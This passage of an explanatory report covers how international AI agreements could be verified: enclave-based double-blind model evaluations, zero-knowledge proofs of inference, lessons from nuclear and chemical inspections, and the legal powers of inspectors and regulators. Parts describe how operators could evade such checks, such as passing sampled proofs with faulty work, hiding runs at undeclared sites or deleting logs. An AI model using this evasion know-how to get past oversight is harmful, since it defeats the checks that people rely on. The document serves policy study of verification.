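A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and a tester can use one without showing each other their secrets:

1. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software.
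2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of that software, and both parties check that it matches the version they expected.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights, and the tester sends in its encrypted questions.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may accept hidden passages if an automatic check shows that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

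If a test returns only a whole-number score from 0 to 1,000, the result carries at most about ten bits of information, while the weights contain eight trillion. Even test code designed to steal secrets could leak almost nothing that way. A tester who receives the model's full answers learns more.

The non-profit OpenMined, which makes the software for this, ran a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a biology data set in place of a secret test. The exercise took 28 minutes with everybody on one call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,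 frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its central goal because neither organisation had a real secret at stake.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets, in which the company did not see the testers' questions and the testers did not see the model's weights. Until then, it had protected testers' questions with contracts and systems that kept no logs, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

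The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users as long as the computer's operator and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire against them. In this trial Google owned the model, operated the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's report. The engineers also found it too difficult to remove all of Google's proprietary code, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran alongside its questions. AVERI knowingly accepted this, as an auditor on good terms with the company reasonably can, but a rival government would not.

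The model ran on a single H100, while a model with trillions of weights needs many linked chips. Trask and colleagues say running on linked chips is their next step. Speed is a smaller problem, since the encryption reduces the chip's performance by less than 5 per cent. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. NIST is also working with OpenMined and expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

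The UN board thinks the confidentiality protections in current chips are unlikely to withstand every method available to a hostile government.

### Devices that both sides must trust

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. Radiation measurements could confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but detailed measurements would also reveal its design. Physicists developed information barriers, sealed devices that take the full measurement and show only a green or red light.

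From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system that would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. American scientists demonstrated a similar device to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component. Neither government later submitted warhead material to such inspections. Under the New START treaty, inspectors used a cruder method from 2011 to 2020, counting the covered objects on a missile without confirming that they were warheads.

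Much of the difficulty lies in who builds the device. The host fears that a device built by the inspector could hide a transmitter, and the inspector fears that one built by the host could show a green light whatever is in the container. They can build several copies and let the inspector choose one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. Simple hardware also helps. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier using a type of processor from the 1970s that has only a few thousand transistors. Its designers could not have planned to sabotage warhead inspections decades later.

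Baker and colleagues say that checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design still needs research. If they are right, a verifier cannot yet take apart a modern AI chip, such as an H100 with its 80 billion transistors, and be sure that it contains nothing extra.

A jointly guarded cluster would reduce the number of chips both sides have to trust. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters to check samples of declared work, and the UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and secure together. American and Chinese engineers might buy the chips at random on the open market, install them together, and post guards from both countries at every door. A company would send in encrypted weights and a record of its work. The cluster would repeat part of the work, release only a yes or no, and erase its memory. A flaw in a chip would be less useful to a spy, who would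 still have to get the data past the other country's guards.

No such cluster exists. If one building held copies of both countries' best models, it would be an extremely valuable target for any intelligence service. Each country could instead host a building where inspectors check only that country's models. That would avoid the problem, but the host could then seize the equipment by force.

### Proofs that need no trusted machine

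In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare a suspect warhead with a genuine one without measuring the secret design. The host sends neutrons through the warhead towards a set of detectors, which it has secretly loaded with starting counts. If 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at one spot, the host loads that detector with 700. If 800 would pass through at another, it loads 200. Every detector then finishes at 1,000 if the warhead is genuine, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a fake produces other totals.

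The host could choose starting counts to suit the fake. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the suspect warhead and which behind the genuine one. A host that doctors one set is caught half the time, and escapes five rounds with a probability of:

(1/2)^5 ≈ 3 per cent

A Princeton team tested the principle on small metal cubes in 2016, but nobody has used it to verify a warhead under a treaty.

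Zero-knowledge proofs do something similar for computer programs. They begin with a commitment, usually a published hash, which fixes the weights without revealing them. Making a commitment alone takes far less time than producing a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the whole calculation behind one run of a seven-billion-weight model took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove it. But anyone checking a commitment without a zero-knowledge proof has to see some of the numbers behind it, including some of the weights.

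A zero-knowledge proof would let anybody check that a language model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular answer to a given prompt, without seeing the model's weights. It would not show whether the model is safe or what other work the chips did.

These proofs have recently become much faster. Anthropic published its FlashProve system on 2 November 2026, and its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify rules on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proofs of the work of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. One H100 chip handles about 111 tokens a second, or a 1,024-token passage every nine seconds.

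Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts the computing needed for a proof at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system uses to read the same text. Proving everything would be impractical, but if the company committed to all its work and the inspector then chose one passage in 1,000 to be proved, the proofs would add only 7 to 9 per cent to the computing used for reading.

The proof may not cover what a customer actually receives, however. By default, FlashProve checks one token per passage, and it does not check the random choices that chatbots normally make among likely words. It also proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On two collections of text, that version's first choice of token differed from the ordinary model's 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of the time. Even at the lower rate, if the differences are independent, the two would agree throughout a 100-token answer this often:

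0.932^100 ≈ 0.1 per cent

A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or its proofs would describe a model that nobody uses.

Two other systems avoid some of these limits but have others. Solberg's own system proves a whole reply, including the random choices. For a model with 32 billion weights, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Song checks random samples of the ordinary calculation, so the provider does not have to change the model it serves. But under the default settings, a provider could get almost half the work wrong and still pass. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

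Proving how somebody trained a model is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof covering 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, after about half an hour spent committing to the weights. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training would take one prover about 8,000 years. Inspectors would have to check samples instead and, as with recomputation, could miss a short stretch of forbidden training.

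### When the inspectorate is the target

A spy who broke into a network of meters and taps in every large data centre could learn where the world's AI chips are and when a rival is training a large model. If the devices also enforced the rules, a saboteur might be able to use them to switch the chips off.

Spies have targeted inspectorates before. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the chemical weapons inspectorate's wireless network in The Hague from a car parked next door. Inspections can also provide cover for spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspectors' equipment in Iraq to listen to the Iraqi military. A government that refuses to let foreign devices into its data centres may have something to hide, but it also has reason to fear spying.

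Baker and colleagues would limit the damage by monitoring only operations that use thousands of chips, vetting and restricting every tap and sensor, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The company could also keep the original data, as it does when a tap gives the verifier only hashes. A power meter is safer than a tap because it doesn't reveal what a chip is calculating, but this also makes its readings weaker evidence.

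Military AI is the hardest case. CSET's *AI Verification* mentions possible rules against lethal autonomous weapons and limits on letting AI decide to use force. To check such a rule, inspectors would need to examine the weapon's software, which could show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. The army could also install different software after the inspectors left. A limit on large military training runs would be easier to check, perhaps if the runs took place in a jointly guarded cluster, but declaring where they take place would give an enemy a list of targets.

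Governments may leave military systems out, as the certification plan does. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends the 1963 test ban, with its exception for underground explosions, as a lesson for designing limits on AI. An exception for military AI would make an agreement easier to sign but leave the same loophole as the certification plan.

### Is the risk manageable?

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear inspections concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has already overcome. In 2025, Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they had identified, although they expected operators to evade the technical checks until research advanced. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology,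 and some of them with existing hardware.

Doubters can reply that inspectors who miscount chips can correct the figure the next year, but nobody can take back stolen model weights. A government that believes its security depends on its lead in AI therefore needs more than a plausible design for protecting secrets. Asia Society expects worries about access and security to make even the talks between the United States and China fragile.

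Checking without taking secrets looks feasible when a company deals with an auditor from a friendly country. Google's trial protected real secrets on both sides, and the remaining obstacles to testing larger models this way look like engineering problems. It looks doubtful between rival states. The United States and Russia have protected real weapon secrets with covers and, in a demonstration, an information barrier, but no two rivals are known to have tried any of these methods on a valuable AI model.

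The United States and China could try to narrow the gap with a trial in which they put a worthless file in a jointly guarded cluster and invite each other's intelligence services to steal it. If either service stole the file and admitted it, the engineers would learn what to fix. If neither reported a theft, the result would be harder to interpret, because a service that had found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret until the cluster held something worth stealing.

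## What legal powers an inspector would need

An international inspector would need rights that hold even when a company, or the government behind it, wants to refuse an inspection. If a company could keep the inspector out, even instruments that the United States and China both trusted would be useless. Apollo and METR, for example, work inside OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI can withdraw its agreement.

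Suppose electricity records show a steady load of 40 megawatts, enough for about 40,000 H100s, on an industrial estate where nobody has declared a data centre. Inspectors would ask the state to declare what is there. They would then demand purchase records, question staff, test the models of any company that seemed involved, and visit its declared sites. If that didn't explain the load, they would want to enter the estate. Someone would then have to report the findings, stop any forbidden work and punish those responsible.

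Two existing inspectorates have powers for most of these steps. The IAEA works under a safeguards agreement with each state, based on a model text from the early 1970s, and in many states also under an Additional Protocol, based on a model from 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty texts give them these rights:

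| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Require declarations | Nuclear material and the design of plants that hold it; under a Protocol, also research, uranium mines and the manufacture of key equipment | Chemical weapons, and plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts |
| Demand documents | Accounting and operating records | Records relevant to the inspection |
| Interview staff | No general right | Anyone who works at the site, with a representative of the state present |
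| Test | Measure and sample nuclear material; under a Protocol, take environmental samples | Analyse samples, which the host usually takes while inspectors watch |
| Enter declared sites | Usually a day's to a week's notice, with some surprise visits; under a Protocol, 24 hours for any place on a site, or two if inspectors are already there | Two to five days' notice for most industrial plants |
| Enter suspected sites | Only with the state's agreement; under a Protocol, environmental sampling at places the agency names | Any place, if another member asks and the Executive Council does not stop it |
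| Report findings | To a board of 35 states, which judges compliance | To the Executive Council of 41 states |
| Order a halt | The board can call on the state to take urgent action | The council can ask the state to put things right by a deadline |
| Impose a penalty | Suspend aid and membership rights; report the state to the UN Security Council | Suspend membership rights; recommend joint measures; refer grave cases to the UN |

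The IAEA's powers are weakest at suspected sites, where an AI inspector would need them most. It has requested a special inspection against a state's wishes only once, in 1993, when it asked North Korea to open two sites that it thought held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Additional Protocol gives inspectors a firmer right of access, but at an undeclared place they may at first only take environmental samples. Training a model leaves no particles to sample, so an AI treaty that copied this clause would achieve very little. AI inspectors would need to count chips, attach meters and copy logs on their first visit.

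The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision, so if both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to object. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, an inspection cannot start until the United States and China both agree. The chemical rule seems much better suited to AI, but nobody knows how well it works, because no state is known to have used it. Governments may fear a retaliatory request, or the embarrassment of accusing another state and finding nothing.

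The rules on interviews would also need to be stronger. An engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret training run with an official from their own government in the room. In 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 allowed inspectors in Iraq to interview anyone they chose in private, outside the country if necessary, and to take the person's family out too. An engineer on a secret AI project would probably need as much protection.

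An AI inspectorate would also need a standing order to preserve evidence, a power that matters less to the other two inspectorates. Even two hours' notice is long enough to delete every log and saved copy of a model. Developers would have to keep these records for a fixed period whether or not anyone had asked for them, and the treaty would have to make deleting them early a violation in itself.

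### When national law gets in the way

A treaty binds governments, while the company that owns the data centre has rights under its own country's law. In the United States, for example, the 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, if an owner refuses a challenge inspection. The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The Senate added a condition that no samples may leave the country for analysis.

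Nobody has tested these limits. An AI treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which would probably want similar protections. A president with the same right of refusal could refuse inspections at almost any important AI site, because leading models have military value. The Chinese government would have little reason to open its sites on those terms.

### Iran shuts out the inspectors

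Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, gives the IAEA the right to visit the country's declared enrichment plants. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of the agreement because it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran the next day. A year later, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of its enrichment sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). Experts believe those sites hold enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs. Iran allowed visits to other places, such as the Bushehr power station.

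Iran may have had motives besides concealment, since a report on what survived the bombing would help anyone planning to bomb it again. Whatever its motives, the IAEA could not verify how much uranium Iran had or check its centrifuges without access, and outside experts worried that Iran was moving the stockpile to undeclared places.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim deal to end their war. Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this would obviously require inspections and that they would happen. A day earlier, Iran's foreign ministry had denied that inspectors were due to visit the bombed sites. In November the agency was still "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection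 gaps*.

The IAEA's legal right was as strong as such rights get, and the sites were declared ones, which should be the easy case. The right still gave Grossi no way to make Iran open them. A long refusal could do even more damage under an AI treaty. With 40,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, a declared site could reach Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in:

10^26 ÷ (40,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 6,250,000 seconds, or about 72 days

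Inspectors locked out for a year could miss five such runs. An AI treaty would therefore need a penalty that starts soon after an operator refuses access, before anyone can prove what happened inside. For instance, the operator might have to switch the site off, and satellites could check whether it was still giving off heat.

### Two hours' notice in Saudi Arabia

The inspection rules proposed for a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would not let the IAEA visit undeclared sites. Many people consider the Additional Protocol the standard mainly because it includes that right. Saudi Arabia recently accepted a safeguards agreement but has not signed an Additional Protocol. The proposed rules, which Reuters saw, would let the IAEA go to any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors were already on such a site, which are the same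 notice periods as in the Protocol.

The text also includes a promise that any enrichment will take place only on a covered site. Inspectors could arrive at a declared plant within hours to check what was happening there, but they could not search for an undeclared one. In a similar AI agreement, a state might admit inspectors to its largest data centre at two hours' notice and promise to train large models nowhere else. The inspectors could check that data centre but could not verify that the state was keeping its promise elsewhere.

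Grossi called the arrangement "very satisfactory" for this agreement, though he would like more countries to adopt the Protocol. As The Jerusalem Post notes, he was running for UN secretary-general at the time and needed the Security Council's permanent members, including the United States, to support him or at least not block him. This doesn't show that ambition affected his judgement, but the founders of an AI inspectorate should take the risk seriously. They could limit its director to one long term and bar them from other international posts for some years afterwards.

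The deal still needs approval from American lawmakers, and the IAEA's board has yet to approve the inspection text.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest thing to an AI inspectorate with legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

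Article 91 of the Act, in the Commission's online edition, allows the Commission to demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses any of these demands faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

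The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations, and the powers are stronger than the short text of the Act suggests. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can demand the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company switch off logging that would record their tests, which helps keep the questions secret. The Commission can therefore legally require the employee-level access that Altman voluntarily promised outside evaluators in September.

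When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the past 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it counts against some of the people who know these models best. For example, Apollo's current work for OpenAI would weigh against appointing it to examine an OpenAI model.

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act include no right to enter a building. Parliament and the member states amended the Act this summer through the Digital Omnibus but left those three articles unchanged. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the package does let the AI Office carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalties for the AI systems it supervises. It is unclear whether the Office could use these powers to inspect a laboratory for its models alone. An earlier draft would have given inspectors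 rights over "premises, documents, employees and data" like those of competition officials, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

So far, the European Commission is known to have used these powers only to ask questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,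 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people, so the whole unit could run six studies of that size at once.

The fines may also be too small. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion expects to gain €1 billion by breaking a rule, and has a 30 per cent chance of being caught. The largest fine is €600 million, so the expected cost is:

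0.3 × €600 million = €180 million

The Commission can also threaten to cut off a company's access to the European market, which would hurt much more. The Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but it exempts purely military uses and research and development before a model reaches the market. A recall would remove a model from European customers, but the company could keep running it in California.

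### What the United States can demand

No American federal law gives officials comparable powers over frontier models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a review of models' national security risks before release, but companies can decline to take part. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order does not compel them to share information about their latest models.

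By August the Trump administration planned to review only closed models, whose developers keep tight control of them, according to Digital Journal's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). This leaves out models with public weights, for which review before release matters most. A developer can withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

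The government may have more power in practice than it has in law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group for federal AI rules, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company that wants federal contracts, or fears the export controls that briefly applied to Fable 5, may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Such pressure can work quickly, but companies cannot easily challenge unpublished criteria, and a foreign government cannot tell whether the criteria relate to safety.

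On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the industry accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee that reviews the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, but the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the accord became binding, the United States would have private auditing with some public backing, close to what Brundage and colleagues want. Until then, a company that dismissed its auditors would lose some goodwill and perhaps some contracts.

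Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, or 0.9 per cent of a $10 billion budget. A developer might be willing to pay that if the violation cut years off its research.

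Some states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, which set up systems to certify independent evaluators and register auditors. These laws could make auditors more trustworthy, but SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect a laboratory. Florida is seeking a stronger measure that would ban OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

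Companies that cooperate on safety also need legal protection. Lau and colleagues report that four customers have filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whether or not that case has merit, a treaty that required companies to pause together would need a law protecting them from such claims.

### What China can demand

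Chinese officials have broader powers over AI services than American officials do, but have aimed them mostly at different risks. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials may inspect the service, and the company must then explain the source and amount of its training data, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.

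A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test such services. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer. The standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and similar harms. A 90 per cent pass mark may be reasonable for those, but it would be dangerously low for requests for instructions on making a pathogen.

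The 2023 measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public in mainland China. European law has a similar gap before release, and the American review depends on consent. An international inspectorate that only combined the powers of national regulators would therefore arrive too late for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. It would need its own right to examine models in training, written into the treaty and into each member's law.

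### Acting on unclear evidence

Most findings will probably be unclear, at least at first. Suppose a power monitor flags 90 per cent of cheating sites and 5 per cent of honest ones, and 20 of 1,000 sites are cheating. It will flag 18 cheating sites and 49 honest ones, so only 27 per cent of the flagged sites are cheating. If inspectors then check those 67 sites with a second, independent method that has the same error rates, it will flag about 16 cheating sites and two or three honest ones, so about 87 per cent of the sites flagged by both methods are cheating.

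An inspectorate that announced a violation after every first alarm would usually be wrong, and it would soon lose its members' trust. But if it waited for near certainty, a forbidden run might finish. The sensible response depends on what a mistake would cost. If C is the cost of stopping an honest operator, H is the harm a halt would prevent at a cheating site, and p is the probability of cheating, a halt is worthwhile when:

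pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose H is $5 billion. Pausing the site for a week costs $50 million, so a pause is justified if p is above 1 per cent. Closing the site permanently costs $20 billion, so closure is justified only if p is above 80 per cent. Inspectors could therefore order a pause after the first alarm and use the week for the second check. No one would consider closing the site unless it failed again.

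States will disagree widely about H. Scher and colleagues, who fear extinction, would accept almost any halt on slight evidence, while the current American administration would accept very few. The treaty should therefore fix in advance which evidence justifies which step, so that members don't reopen the argument in every case. It should also limit how often inspectors can pause one site, because a rival that arranged a false alarm every week could impose costs of $2.6 billion a year without proving anything.

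Inspectors may also be unable to reach a conclusion because the state has obstructed them. The IAEA's model agreement deals with this well. The agency's board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material, so it doesn't have to prove that somebody did. Without a similar clause in an AI treaty, the safest course for a state breaking the treaty would be to block inspections.

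But a failure to verify compliance does not prove a breach, as Iraq showed. In March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological weapons inspectors there, told the Security Council that he needed months to finish the remaining disarmament tasks. The United States and its allies invaded later that month and found no stockpiles. An AI inspectorate should report "in breach" and "could not verify" as separate findings with separate consequences. A finding of "could not verify" might justify switching off a site until inspectors could return, but not sanctions against a whole economy.

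### Who could overrule the inspectors

Companies and governments will want a way to correct inspectors' mistakes. In the EU, a company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach.

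ARI proposes a tighter limit for American law. Senior officials could immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The MIRI draft would let the technical body's director tighten the thresholds for up to thirty days. That seems a long time to leave such power with one person, though ARI's 72 hours might be too short to examine the records of thousands of AI agents.

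An international body could reduce the danger by dividing the work. Its inspectors would publish their findings, and no government could edit or delay the report except to remove secrets. The director could order a short pause, which would end unless a council of member states extended it. The council or the members would decide on penalties. The accused state would have no vote, as in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council could still protect an ally by ending a pause early, but only after the report was public.

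It would also have to work quickly. Outsiders exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In those 52 months a developer could complete about fifteen training runs of 100 days each. A state that expects to lose can also withdraw from the treaty. Both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention require only about three months' notice, nearly enough time for one such run. An AI treaty would need a longer notice period, inspections that continue throughout it, and penalties agreed in advance for a state that leaves while under investigation.

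### The Security Council veto

The IAEA and the OPCW can both refer a serious case to the Security Council, the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions or authorise force. Either decision needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the council votes on ways to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. If an AI treaty relied on the council for its penalties, the United States and China, which have the most advanced models, could block any penalties against themselves.

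A veto can also shut down an investigation. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's membership rights. An AI inspectorate should likewise get its budget and its right to investigate from its own members, so that the Security Council cannot end its work.

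The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the veto problem in another way. Under resolution 2231, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025. The council did not pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned in September. China and Russia rejected the result as invalid, which weakened the sanctions because each country has to enforce them itself.

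An AI treaty could borrow the idea. If a state was found to have locked out inspectors, other members would automatically be barred from selling it chips, and only a large majority could restore the trade. The penalty might work against a country that imports most of its chips, but it would be weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and against China as it learns to make its own. Governments would also find it harder to agree to such a rule than they did in 2015, because the United States and China would have to accept automatic sanctions against themselves. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted them in 2015 because the sanctions were for Iran.
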